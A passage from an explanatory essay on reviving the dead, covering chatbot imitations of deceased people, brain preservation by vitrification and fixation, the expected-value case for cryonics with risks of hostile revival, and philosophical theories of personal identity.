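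Some of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since Peng and colleagues used many new experiments, while Park and colleagues did best on standard opinion questions. Their revised study also used a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, and repeated a test that earlier twins had failed, which measures whether an imitation resembles its own person more than it does a generic respondent. With interviews and surveys, the model matched the person 73% of the time and the generic respondent 64%, so the imitations now capture something individual, at least about opinions.

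These conditions were favourable because the participants were alive to answer a long list of well-chosen questions, whereas Marta's revivers can't interview her. The tests also covered answers and choices, not memories. A model might correctly predict Marta's view of the death penalty without containing any information about the conversation that led her to it.

### What mourners accept

Bereaved people seem to need far less. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), a University of Colorado Boulder study by Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 16 people chatted with imitations of someone they had lost. Each supplied a short description of that person's character and way of talking. A researcher pasted the participants' messages into GPT-4, lightly edited the replies and sent them back. In one version the chatbot spoke as the dead person, and in the other it described them in the third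 person.

The participants cared most about whether the replies sounded right. One man's chatbot got his stepfather's background right but greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have. "That's not him anymore," the man said, and he couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman accepted *mija*, a Spanish endearment, from her imitation grandmother, but other Spanish phrases spoiled the effect. Another participant found the third-person version more lifelike because her real grandmother had talked at people instead of with them. The researchers hadn't known that, so the resemblance was accidental.

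The study was small, and everyone in it was willing to try such a chatbot. Each conversation lasted about twenty minutes, and most replies took a minute or more. Even so, several participants felt they were talking to the person they had lost, and one thanked her grandmother for keeping a promise to visit her after death. The chatbots had been given only a few paragraphs of information. In Park and colleagues' study, replacing the interviews with bullet points that removed the person's way of speaking hardly affected the predictions. Evidently a simulation can get a person's voice right and their beliefs wrong, or the reverse, and a mourner may not notice that the beliefs are wrong.

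Long use of a deadbot can also change how people remember the dead. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people in China who had talked to deadbots for at least a month. Participants left out facts they thought shameful and corrected replies that felt wrong. One woman told her chatbot, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." One man excused his imitation uncle's memory lapses because his uncle was old. Over time, participants remembered the dead as kinder and began to confuse invented scenes with real ones. Anyone who later used these relatives' memories to rebuild the dead would take some of the chatbot's inventions as evidence.

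Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish immortality-for-others, which satisfies the people left behind, from immortality-for-self, which would bring back the person who died. Immortality-for-others becomes easier as information about the person disappears, because the copy has fewer remembered details to match. Once Marta's daughter and everyone else who knew her had died, a copy of almost any retired schoolteacher would pass for her. Immortality-for-self becomes harder, because more of Marta has to be guessed.

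Marta's revivers could check their work better than her family could. They could hold back a few of her letters, rebuild her from everything else, and ask the revived Marta about events that only those letters mention. Correct answers would be good evidence that they had recovered some of what she knew and not just copied her manner. But no such test could check memories that left no trace. The revived Marta might describe an afternoon from her childhood in detail, and neither she nor anyone else could tell whether it had happened.

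## What brain preservation keeps, and the risk of a hostile revival

A preserved brain might still contain Marta's memory of the childhood afternoon that her records leave out. If the tissue kept whatever physically stored her memories, her revivers could read this one instead of inventing it. But Marta would have to hand over her brain long before anyone could revive her, without knowing who would have it by then.

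### Freezing, vitrifying and fixing a brain

Cold preserves tissue by slowing chemical reactions. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule of thumb that every 10 °C of cooling halves the reaction rate. Cooling from body temperature to that of liquid nitrogen, −196 °C, halves the rate about 23 times, so a day's worth of decay would take roughly 28,000 years. Reaching that temperature without damage is the hard part, because ice crystals tear tissue apart.

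Vitrification prevents ice from forming. Technicians pump cryoprotectants, a medical antifreeze, through the blood vessels until they have replaced much of the water, then cool the brain until it hardens like glass. But water leaves the brain faster than cryoprotectants can enter it. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a critical review by a supporter of chemical preservation, the brain loses half its weight or more, and practitioners take the shrinkage as a sign that the procedure went well. Electron microscopes show synapses in the shrunken tissue, but nobody has managed to trace the neurons' branches through it.

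This matters because the usual test of quality is whether a brain is traceable, meaning someone could follow each synapse back to the neurons it connects. In early 2026, Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine published the most detailed look yet at vitrified brains. When they partly rehydrated rabbit brains, the neurons looked more normal, though still not clearly traceable. When they removed more of the cryoprotectant, some neurons burst. The team says it has since solved this problem but hasn't published the data.

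Chemical fixation uses aldehydes such as formaldehyde to lock proteins in place, which stops decay almost at once. It also kills the tissue by any current medical standard, so nobody could warm a fixed brain and restart it. Revivers would have to either repair it with technology that doesn't exist or scan it and run the result as a program, which raises the question of whether the program would be Marta. Vitrification at least leaves open the possibility of waking the original brain.

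In 2015 Aurelia Song, whose company Nectome now sells brain preservation, combined the two methods in a technique called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. Fixing the brain first holds its structure in place while the cryoprotectants enter slowly. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Nectome's own account, describes how the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth checked the results for a $100,000 prize. He watched Song preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days, put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them, and did the cutting and imaging himself. He and fellow neuroscientist Sebastian Seung then traced neurons through samples from randomly chosen regions and awarded Song the prize. This is strong evidence that the method works in a laboratory, although nobody can yet image an entire mammal brain in that much detail.

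### The minutes after death

Song's prize-winning method has to begin while the animal is unconscious but alive, because once the heart stops, the brain's small blood vessels begin to fail and preservatives can no longer reach all of the tissue. The law does not allow the procedure to begin while a person is still alive.

Song originally hoped for a two-hour window after death. She tested this on a 46-year-old man who had died of the nerve disease ALS and donated his body to research. She began pumping in preservatives about 90 minutes after his death. Some brain regions received none, and Hayworth thought that even a region that had received them was not traceable. Song still considers this the best-preserved whole human brain in the world. After further experiments on rats, she shortened the window to twelve minutes, which applies only if the patient has taken a blood thinner beforehand.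 She can complete the necessary surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes.

The exact limit is uncertain. Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, reviewed 60 studies of how well fluid flows through the brain after circulation has stopped. Flow worsened quickly with longer delays, but there was no consistent cut-off. In the study closest to Song's procedure, one pig's brain was in good condition after a 13.8-minute delay, and two others failed after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. Three pigs are too few to establish a limit. Other experimenters got fluid into at least part of the brain after 30 or even 60 minutes, often with cooling or drugs, but a partly preserved brain may have lost much of what matters.

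Even a twenty-minute limit would exclude most people, since someone who dies at home overnight has missed it by morning. Nectome therefore relies on assisted dying. The patient swallows the drug, and the team starts work as soon as somebody declares death. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 American physicians about ways to shorten the delay. About 71% would let doctors prescribe a blood thinner to a dying patient for this purpose. Fewer, 44%, would let the team start while an unconscious patient's heart was still beating, and 29% were against it.

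People who miss the window can still have their brains removed and soaked in preservatives. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) used CT scans to track cryoprotectant soaking into three human brains and found that it took about nine months to spread throughout. When they rushed the process with samples from a dog, ice damaged the white matter. The three human donors had been dead for 46 to 117 hours before fixation, and soaking can't restore structures that decayed in that time.

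### Whether vitrified tissue can work again

Researchers can sometimes rewarm vitrified tissue and test whether it still works. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) did this in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, using slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, each about a third of a millimetre thick. After up to a week in storage, the neurons fired and signalled to one another again. The slices could also undergo long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses that neuroscientists think underlies learning. A standard burst of stimulation strengthened the signals by 38% in the vitrified slices and 58% in fresh ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

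German and colleagues then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull. Only about one attempt in three produced usable tissue, and those brains had shrunk to around 70% of normal weight. The team cut the rewarmed brains into slices to test them, so no mouse was revived. Brain slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours even without vitrification, so nobody knows whether the recovery would have lasted. The team warns against applying the results directly to large organs, and a human brain is nearly 3,000 times as heavy as a mouse's.

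Preservation of larger organs is also improving. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota revived pig kidneys that had spent a year in cold storage (Phelan, 2026, *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year*). A pig kidney weighs about 100 grams, less than a tenth as much as a human brain, and has no blood-brain barrier to keep cryoprotectants out.

The most direct evidence about memory comes from the worm *C. elegans*. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after vitrification and revival. One of the paper's authors ran the experiment, and nobody has independently replicated it. The result shows that a simple memory can survive the process, but a worm has only about 300 neurons, so it gives little idea of how much of a human memory would survive.

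In some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients wake up with their memories and personalities intact. According to *Structural brain preservation*, this implies that long-term memory lies in the brain's structure, which stays in place when the activity stops. Short-term memory probably depends on ongoing activity, so Marta would likely lose her last minutes or hours.

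### What neuroscientists expect to survive

In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this inference (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). They invited researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory and people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12% of the first group and 7% of the second responded. The invitation said the survey was about memory and didn't mention preservation, which should have reduced the number of enthusiasts for preservation among the respondents.

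About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. They were much less sure that anyone could read a memory from an inactive brain. Assuming aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation had gone perfectly, their median estimate was a 41% chance that the brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate for a whole-brain emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists had also recorded the activity of the original animal's brain cells.

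Few respondents put the chance of decoding memories near the median of 40%. Most answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median estimate for emulation was almost the same, which is odd because an emulation needs far more of the information than decoding a few memories does. Respondents may have been giving a rough sense of whether preservation works at all. The memory specialists' median was 30%, against 50% for the conference group, but there were too few specialists for the difference to be statistically significant.

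The physicians in the 2025 survey were more doubtful. For a patient whose brain was intact down to the synapses, they gave a median chance of 25.5% that it still held enough memory and personality to make revival possible. Most physicians don't study how memory works, so the neuroscientists' answers should probably count for more. But respondents in both surveys were judging an ideal preservation, and the man with ALS did not get one. Two of the three researchers who ran both surveys work for organisations involved in preservation, and one of them, Andrew McKenzie, also co-wrote the review of blood flow and the study of soaking. A small group of sympathetic people produces much of the evidence in this field, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

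### Emulation, and the people already in storage

The neuroscientists also estimated when somebody would first emulate a member of each of three species.

| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

They answered in autumn 2024, and AI could speed up research enough to make these dates too late. But researchers would still have to collect the missing wiring diagrams and recordings of neurons. The most encouraging recent result is a computer model of a whole fly brain, reconstructed from preserved slices, that partly reproduces how flies feed. But feeding is an instinct that flies share, so the model doesn't show that a preserved brain keeps an individual's memories. To show that, researchers would have to train a fly, preserve it and find the effects of the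 training in its emulation.

Preservation organisations report having several hundred people in storage and thousands more signed up. Long-established providers such as Alcor and the Cryonics Institute rely on cold and cryoprotectants, while Nectome offers fixation followed by cold storage. Many more people like the idea than use it. In a survey of 1,487 Americans, 6% said they had decided to be preserved (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021, *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation*).

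Most people already in storage are probably in worse condition than the man with ALS, since Song says that emergency cryonics teams usually take much longer than 90 minutes. She competes with those teams, but the published images give little reason to disagree. If a brain is too damaged to trace today, nobody can show that the information is still there, though a future technique might infer the missing connections.

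### The argument that Marta has nothing to lose

The physics teacher Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed cryonics, wrote in 1964 that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave" even for someone who doubts future science. If preservation fails, Marta stays dead, as she would have anyway, and if it works, she lives again. Game theorists would say that preservation weakly dominates burial, because it is never worse and sometimes better. Shaw, the bioethicist who defended cryonics against the charge of being unnatural, compares the choice to Pascal's wager on God and calls the possible benefit "virtually infinite".

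Preservation has drawbacks. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, gives a price of $80,000 or more, which people usually cover with life insurance, and notes that preservation can make mourning harder for the family. If Marta chose assisted dying to avoid the delay, she might give up some weeks worth living. Supporters reply that these drawbacks are tiny compared with centuries of extra life.

Story, a philosopher, objects that revival could leave Marta worse off than death would. He says a person is in a trap situation when their life has permanently stopped being worth living and they cannot end it. Some patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression are already in one. A person in a trap can neither commit suicide nor be frozen again, the two options Ettinger had assumed would be open to anyone who disliked the future.

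Story's earlier essay, also called *Cryonics* (2022), describes four revivals that go badly. One patient wakes with dementia, and machines keep her alive for centuries. Another can't adapt to a society that forbids suicide and can prevent it. Researchers perform painful studies on a third, a rare specimen from the twenty-first century. The fourth wakes in a virtual world whose owner profits from its inhabitants and won't let them leave. Her mind runs at 1,000 times normal speed, so fifty years of operation feel like 50,000 years of depression. Story does not rely on the possibility that we already live in a simulation whose makers punish cryonics customers, because no evidence supports it.

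However unlikely these cases are, they refute the claim that Marta has nothing to lose. Whether preservation is a bad bet depends on how likely the traps are and how bad they would be.

### When the bet is worth taking

Let *g* be the chance of a good revival and *b* the chance of a trap. Let *G* be what Marta gains from a good revival and *B* what she loses in a trap, both measured in years of good life, and let *c* be the cost of preservation in the same units. Staying dead counts as zero, which believers in quantum immortality would dispute. The expected value of preservation is

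*V* = *gG* − *bB* − *c*

If the cost is negligible, preservation is worth choosing when *gG* is greater than *bB*, or equivalently when

*g*/*b* > *B*/*G*

If a trap is fifty times as bad as a good revival is good, Marta needs a good revival to be more than fifty times as likely as a trap. The overall chance of revival makes no difference, because halving both *g* and *b* leaves their ratio unchanged. Nectome's post *Less Dead* advertises "a non-Pascal's wager version of cryonics", presumably meaning that its customers don't have to bet on a tiny chance. But better preservation makes Marta more useful to cruel revivers as well as kind ones, so it improves the ratio only by preventing traps caused by brain damage.

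This example starts with the neuroscientists' 40% for an ideally preserved brain. Suppose Marta has a 25% chance of being preserved that well, a 50% chance that her brain stays cold until revival is possible, and an 80% chance that somebody then revives her. Multiplying all four figures gives a 4% chance of revival. If one revival in forty is a trap, *b* is 0.1% and *g* is 3.9%. A good revival gives her 1,000 good years. In the first column below, a trap lasts a century, and each year in it is ten times as bad as a good year is good. The second column uses Story's 50,000 years of depression, each as bad as a good year is good.

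| | A century of torment | 50,000 years of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a trap (*B*) | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Good revivals needed per trap | more than 1 | more than 50 |
| Good revivals expected per trap | 39 | 39 |
| Expected value before costs | 39 − 1 = 38 years | 39 − 50 = −11 years |

The probabilities are the same in both columns, so the answers differ only because of the length of the trap. The second column is arguably unfair, because it lets the machine lengthen the bad life but not the good one. If a kind virtual world also ran for 50,000 subjective years, Marta would again need only one good revival per trap, and the comparison would depend on how intense the suffering was. Calling the benefit infinite, as Shaw nearly does, doesn't justify the wager if a trap could also last forever, because the formula then subtracts one infinity from another and has no defined result.

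The overall chance of revival does matter once preservation requires giving something up. In the first column, the average revival is worth 38/0.04 = 950 good years. If Marta values the money and the lost weeks together at one good year, she should choose preservation only if her chance of revival is above 1 in 950. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can reasonably decline without worrying about traps.

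Story also argues that Marta can't properly estimate *G*. Living in the distant future would probably be a transformative experience, one that changes what a person knows and wants so much that she can't judge beforehand how good it would be for her. Someone from 400 BC, for example, could hardly have judged whether life in the modern United States would suit them. This problem seems to affect good revivals more than bad ones, because Marta can know that she wouldn't want centuries of agony without understanding the customs of 2400. A cautious person might therefore give less weight to *G* than to *B*, although Story accepts that someone could still rationally choose preservation out of curiosity.

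### Why anyone would revive a stranger

How likely Marta is to be revived well rather than trapped depends mostly on who would want her back. By the time revival is possible, her daughter may be dead or in storage too. A provider might revive her because it promised to, or a charity might do it for the same reasons that ambulance crews treat strangers. Kindness seems the most likely motive for reviving a retired schoolteacher, since she would benefit most. But kind revivers could still trap her. Story points out that a virtual world might forbid suicide for sensible paternalistic reasons, and the rule could be a disaster for someone much less suited to that world than its other residents.

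Historians might revive her out of curiosity. If they wanted her to talk, they would have good reason to treat her well. But if they could read her memories directly, they would not need her cooperation and might not need to wake her.

Medical researchers are more worrying, because the first few people they revive could wake with terrible damage even if everyone involved meant well. As one commenter wrote in the forum discussion *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, "someone has to be the first attempted revival". Marta could reduce this risk by asking to be revived only after the method had worked many times on animals and on volunteers.

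Companies might want Marta for profit. The same discussion imagines digital copies of preserved brains that anyone can download, and companies that make her read every page on the internet to rank search results. The usual reply is that hostile revivers have little reason to want old brains, because if they need workers, they can build minds that don't object to the work. That is convincing for a society that knows how to design minds, but less so for an earlier one that can only copy brains. There, a preserved brain might be the cheapest mind available, especially if the law still counted its owner as dead.

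Cruel people don't generally need old brains either, since a sadist with enough computing power could create new victims. But retributivists want the particular person who did wrong. Another commenter's biggest fear was a future society that builds a hell for people it has come to regard as sinners, perhaps for eating meat or giving too little to charity. Preservation would make such people much easier to punish and leave less doubt about whether the revivers had the right person.

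The reply removes some motives for a hostile revival, but it doesn't cover early experiments, punishment, or a period when copying is cheap. I would guess that kind revivals are still much more likely than cruel ones, because reviving a damaged brain takes a lot of work and a revived Marta would be valuable mostly to herself. It is much harder to say whether they are fifty times as likely.

### Whether staying alive carries the same risk

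People who are still alive face a similar risk, because a hostile power with advanced technology could keep them alive against their will. Hardly anyone treats this as a reason to die early, and some participants in the discussion conclude that the risk of a hostile revival isn't a reason to refuse preservation either.

The comparison does show that a small chance of a trap isn't enough by itself to rule out preservation. If Marta at eighty would accept a heart operation that gave her ten more years, she already accepts some risk for the sake of more life. But preservation might expose her to three hundred years of changing governments and owners instead of ten. In storage she also couldn't read the news, move to another country or refuse treatment, as she can while she is alive, and she might not learn of any trouble until after she was revived.

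One commenter added that many of our ancestors were born into conditions we would consider worse than death, yet few killed themselves. That is a good reason not to assume that a poor or strange future would be unbearable. But it doesn't address the risk of being revived and prevented from dying, because nearly all of those ancestors could have ended their lives.

### Orders to destroy the brain

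Marta could try to lower the risk with a destruction clause, an instruction to destroy her brain if certain things happen. Possible triggers in the discussion's opening post are a hostile AI being about to take control or a dictator's army being close to winning a world war. Her brain would have to be destroyed before anyone revived her, because the worst revivers would ignore a "do not resuscitate" request.

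A clause also has a price, since some futures look dangerous and turn out well. Suppose hers would prevent half of the traps and a tenth of the good revivals. With the numbers used earlier, the expected values become:

| | A century of torment | 50,000 years of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Without the clause | 39 − 1 = 38 years | 39 − 50 = −11 years |
| With the clause | 35.1 − 0.5 = 34.6 years | 35.1 − 25 = 10.1 years |

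The clause does Marta more harm than good if traps are fairly short, but it turns a bad bet into a good one if they are very long. One participant preferred to postpone revival during bad times, because conditions might improve. That would keep good revivals possible, but a hostile power could still find the brain.

The method of preservation affects how the clause would work. A provider could destroy a vitrified brain by letting it warm up and decay. A fixed brain is much tougher. Song kept half of a preserved rat brain at 60 °C overnight, and its structure looked almost the same as that of the half she had kept cold. The provider would have to burn a brain like that and, if it had already been scanned, find and delete every copy of the scan.

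The organisation storing the brain would normally carry out the order, but someone would need to be able to enforce it if the organisation refused. Marta would be legally dead and unable to sue. Her contract might allow her daughter to sue, but her daughter will die too. A trust could last longer. Marta could leave money for a trustee to inspect the storage, decide whether a trigger had occurred and take the organisation to court. She would need to define the triggers precisely, because vague ones would make mistakes and corruption more likely, and a trustee two centuries later might have trouble even understanding her language.

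Even a determined trustee would depend on the courts. As long as Marta's brain legally counts as human remains, an order to cremate it may be fairly easy to defend. If revival starts to look possible, judges may begin to treat preserved people as patients, and destroying one could become a crime. One commenter warned that a provider might then refuse to take the legal risk. A fast takeover by an AI might also leave no time to act.

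A trustee might therefore be able to stop a bankrupt provider from selling Marta's brain, but not a government that had seized the building. To protect against the government, Marta would have to choose triggers that went off years earlier, while someone could still legally burn the brain. These early triggers are also the most likely to destroy it during a crisis that later passes.

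## Whether the revived person is the one who died

Marta's contract, her trust and her order to burn the brain all rest on her assumption that the woman who might wake would be Marta herself. If that woman would be a new person with Marta's memories, then the life Marta paid for and the torment she tried to prevent would be a stranger's.

The question is about numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual. A friend who says Marta was "a different person" after she retired means that she changed, and she could only change if she still existed. The woman who wakes in 2400 might likewise be more cheerful than Marta ever was and still be Marta. She might also match Marta in every detail and be someone else, just as identical twins are two people.

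Theories of identity disagree about three kinds of revival: a scan of Marta's preserved brain, a reconstruction of her mind from records, and a random match, in which Almond's generator describes her brain just before she died by an extremely unlikely coincidence. Assume that all three programs are conscious and that each believes it is Marta.

### What would make her Marta

On biological views, Marta is a living organism and lasts only as long as that organism does. None of the three programs is an organism, so all of them are new people. Even waking her actual brain might not bring her back if surgeons put it into a new body. Most animalists, who think that each of us is a human animal, believe that an animal doesn't go with its transplanted brain any more than it goes with a donated liver. Most people would say instead that Marta had gained a new body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's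 *Personal Identity* explains why animalists accept their view. A human animal sits in Marta's chair and seems to think. If Marta isn't that animal, two thinkers are sitting there, and it is hard to see how she could know which one she is.

If Marta has a soul, she survives wherever it goes, and her revivers couldn't tell from a file where that is. Philosophers called anticriterialists face a similar uncertainty without relying on souls, because they think continuity of mind and body is evidence of survival but doesn't always guarantee it.

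Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century prefer some kind of psychological continuity. The simplest version, on which Marta is whoever remembers her experiences, fails because people forget. Suppose that Marta at forty remembers winning a school prize, and that at eighty she remembers being forty but has forgotten the prize. By the memory test, the girl is the same person as the forty-year-old, and the forty-year-old is the same person as the old woman, but the girl and the old woman are different people, which is impossible. Philosophers therefore count chains of overlapping links between mental states, including beliefs and preferences as well as memories. Two states are linked when the later one exists largely because of the earlier one.

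The scanned Marta remembers her wedding because the original did, although philosophers disagree about whether copying is the right kind of cause. Some of the rebuilt Marta's mind also comes from the original, such as an opinion that the AI found in a letter. But her French may come from other French speakers, and the AI may have invented her memories of childhood afternoons. The random Marta seems to remember the wedding too, but the original's life played no part in producing that memory or anything else in her mind.

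One could drop the causal condition and say that a matching mind is enough. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. On that view the random Marta is as genuine as the scanned one. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, concedes that an upload is a different individual, or token, but thinks that preserving the type may be worth the loss. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives a reason to doubt that the type is enough. If he were killed and a perfect twin lived on, the twin's survival might be a small consolation to him, but he would much rather survive.

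Robert Nozick's theory adds a comparison between candidates. Marta is whoever continues her most closely, provided that the continuation is close enough and its features come from hers. The table shows what each view implies if only one revival takes place.

| View | Scan | Rebuild from records | Random match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | No | No | No |
| Soul | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
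| Psychological continuity with a causal link | Yes, if copying is a suitable cause | Depends on how much comes from her | No |
| Matching mind, whatever the cause | Yes | Only if the match is close | Yes |
| Closest continuer | Yes, if copying is a suitable cause | Only if it is close enough | No |

### Two equally good copies

Suppose the technicians run Marta's scan on two machines. Both women got their memories from her in the same way, so nothing could make one of them Marta and not the other. But they can't both be Marta, because then they would be the same person, and one can have a headache while the other feels fine.

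The usual answer is a non-branching rule, under which Marta survives only if exactly one person at a time continues her mind. The philosopher Olson's *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* presents the standard objection that this is arbitrary, because the second upload does nothing to the first. The rule also makes survival oddly insecure. If the scan stays on file and somebody runs it again in 2450, the woman who has been Marta since 2400 ceases to exist, and a new woman with the same memories takes her place without anyone noticing.

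Nozick's theory has a similar problem. Suppose an AI rebuilds Marta from records in 2300, and surgeons wake her stored brain in 2400. If a brain in storage doesn't count as a continuer, the rebuilt woman is Marta for a century and then stops being Marta because of an operation performed elsewhere. The philosopher David Lewis avoided such results by proposing that two people were there all along, sharing one life until the split. But then the number of people living Marta's life in 2010 depends on what technicians do centuries later.

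People outside philosophy seem less troubled by duplication. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri told American participants about Derek, who uses a teletransporter to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars at the same time, and 70% said that Derek hugged both women. In another version, surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies, and 73% gave the same answer. These results suggest that the ordinary idea of a person allows someone to be in two places at once, but they don't remove the contradiction.

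Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. If the technicians offered to delete one copy so that Marta could survive as the other, she would gain nothing by accepting. She has reason to want somebody in the future to be psychologically continuous with her, and a double upload gives her two such people. Parfit thought any cause could produce this continuity, so the scan preserves what matters and the rebuild preserves some of it. The random match does not, although the woman would feel just the same. His view is harder to accept when the copies' lives differ. If one Marta will wake in a garden and the other in a hell, she has reason to look forward to one life and dread the other, but Parfit would say there is no further fact about which one she will get.

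Olson also describes a problem that arises with only one copy. In his example, two societies own the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks the real Wittgenstein has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract foreign visitors. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan. If Marta's daughter asked the engineers for her mother "and not just a copy", they would have no different procedure to follow.

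### Chalmers on rebuilding people from records

Chalmers uses the term "reconstructive uploading" for rebuilding a person from records. If a superintelligent AI reconstructed Einstein from scans, genes, recordings, writings and other people's testimony, an optimist would say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that at best a copy of him had survived. Chalmers argues that reconstruction from brain scans is much like ordinary uploading with a delay, so people should probably take the same attitude to both. He thinks much the same options apply to reconstruction from other records.

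That last step seems too quick. An AI working from Marta's letters has to fill the gaps in her memories with what it knows about other people, which doesn't happen when someone wakes from a coma.

Chalmers is also unsure whether a person survives ordinary uploading. He makes the case against survival by imagining a scan that leaves a man called Dave unharmed. The man who was scanned is still Dave and keeps his house and friends, so the program seems to be someone else. It is hard to see how destroying Dave's brain would turn the program into Dave. Chalmers makes the case for survival by imagining that 1% of Dave's brain is replaced each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave is entirely digital after 100 months, and no single month seems to have killed him. If the process could take hours or seconds instead, an instant upload might not be very different.

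Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload and considers gradual uploading safest. That method needs working neurons, so Marta's revivers would have to wake her first, which looks more feasible with a vitrified brain than with a chemically fixed one. If she trusts only gradual uploading, she has a reason to choose vitrification even if fixation preserves more detail. Wiley and Koene (2016) reject the preference for gradual uploading in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. If they are right, she can choose whichever method preserves more information.

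### Keeping everything that might carry identity

Turchin is more confident that copies are the original person. He argues that they probably are if souls don't exist, and he would count a copy as Marta if she couldn't tell from her own experience whether she was the copy or the original. But on biological views, a copy isn't the original person even if souls don't exist. The Stanford encyclopedia also describes a case that is a counterexample to his test. A woman steps into a box, and a machine creates a perfect duplicate of her in an identical box. Neither woman can tell which one she is, but one has existed for decades and the other for a minute. Turchin could reply that this difference doesn't matter, which would bring him close to Parfit's view.

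Because the question is unsettled, Turchin recommends a "conservative approach to identity", which means preserving as many traces of a person as possible. Turchin and Chernyakov would preserve more than data. If identity depends on particular atoms, cold storage keeps them. If it depends on an unbroken physical process, somebody could keep one going, as people still tend flames lit from the fires of Hiroshima. A laboratory might also keep a piece of Marta's brain alive and later grow a new brain from it, though the result might be Marta with almost none of her memories.

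This policy makes sense when the things to preserve are cheap to keep and don't conflict, such as a lock of hair and a hard drive. But slicing a brain to scan it destroys the chance of waking it. Turchin and Chernyakov also concede that nobody can currently measure this kind of identity, so nobody could confirm that the flame or the tissue had helped, and there would always be something else to preserve. The policy is even less useful once revival becomes possible, because revivers who could either scan Marta's brain now or wait for a way to wake it would have a reason to keep waiting as long as any doubt remained.

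### Sixty per cent of a person

Real revivals would probably be less exact than the ones in thought experiments. Suppose the rebuilt woman has 60% of Marta's memories, beliefs and habits. A stroke that destroyed the other 40% would leave Marta injured but alive, and ordinary ageing can change a person as much. If someone keeps 90% of her memories, beliefs and habits each decade, she keeps 0.9⁵, or about 59%, after fifty years. By that measure, the rebuilt woman is about as close to the dying Marta as Marta at eighty was to herself at thirty. But Marta at eighty still had the same living brain, and most of her memories, beliefs and habits had carried over from each year to the next.

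It also matters how the AI handles the other 40%. If it leaves the gaps empty, the woman will say that she can't remember her tenth birthday, as a patient with amnesia might. Anyone who would accept a perfect rebuild as Marta could reasonably call her a damaged survivor. If the AI fills the gaps with invented events, she is more like a relative who has much of Marta's character but a different past, though parts of that past never happened. It would be unfair to call her an impostor, because she sincerely believes that she is Marta, but the word might suit a company that sold her to the daughter without disclosing the invented memories. Revivers could at least tell her which memories are invented.

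Some philosophers would say that survival comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line at which recovering one more letter turns the rebuild from a stranger into Marta. But a percentage doesn't show which parts of her matter most, and percentages for separate rebuilds can't be added together to count two 60% rebuilds as more than one Marta.

Turchin and Chernyakov point out a paradox in aiming for high fidelity. Revivers would work hard to recover Marta's traits and then immediately start changing her to suit life in 2400, so it might be simpler to revive her already improved. Chalmers's view of enhancement suggests a reason to change her gradually instead. He thinks a person can survive a complete mental overhaul if it happens one component at a time, with reasonable continuity at every stage, and reviving Marta already improved would skip those stages.

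### What philosophers and the public think

Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological view of identity, 17% a biological view and 12% the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. The philosophers also judged teletransportation, which destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Overall, 38% called it survival and 31% called it death. Among those with a psychological view, 67% called it survival and 22% death, compared with 12% and 70% among those with a biological view.

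In a 2020 survey of a broader group of philosophers, 40% said that teletransportation is death and 35% said that it is survival. For replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54% said death and 28% said survival. Doubts about whether a program can be conscious probably explain much of the difference, since a teletransported person still has a biological brain. If so, fewer than 54% may think that a conscious upload would be someone else.

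For *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024), Thornton, Lang and colleagues showed 128 people a website with video clips about two uploaded characters. Afterwards, 38% said they would upload if their body was dying, and 28% would accept surviving as a copy. Most worried that the upload would not truly be them. In a ranking of possible drawbacks, mental abuse or torture came first, and being "just a copy or clone" tied for third. The sample was small, and the clips may have influenced the answers.

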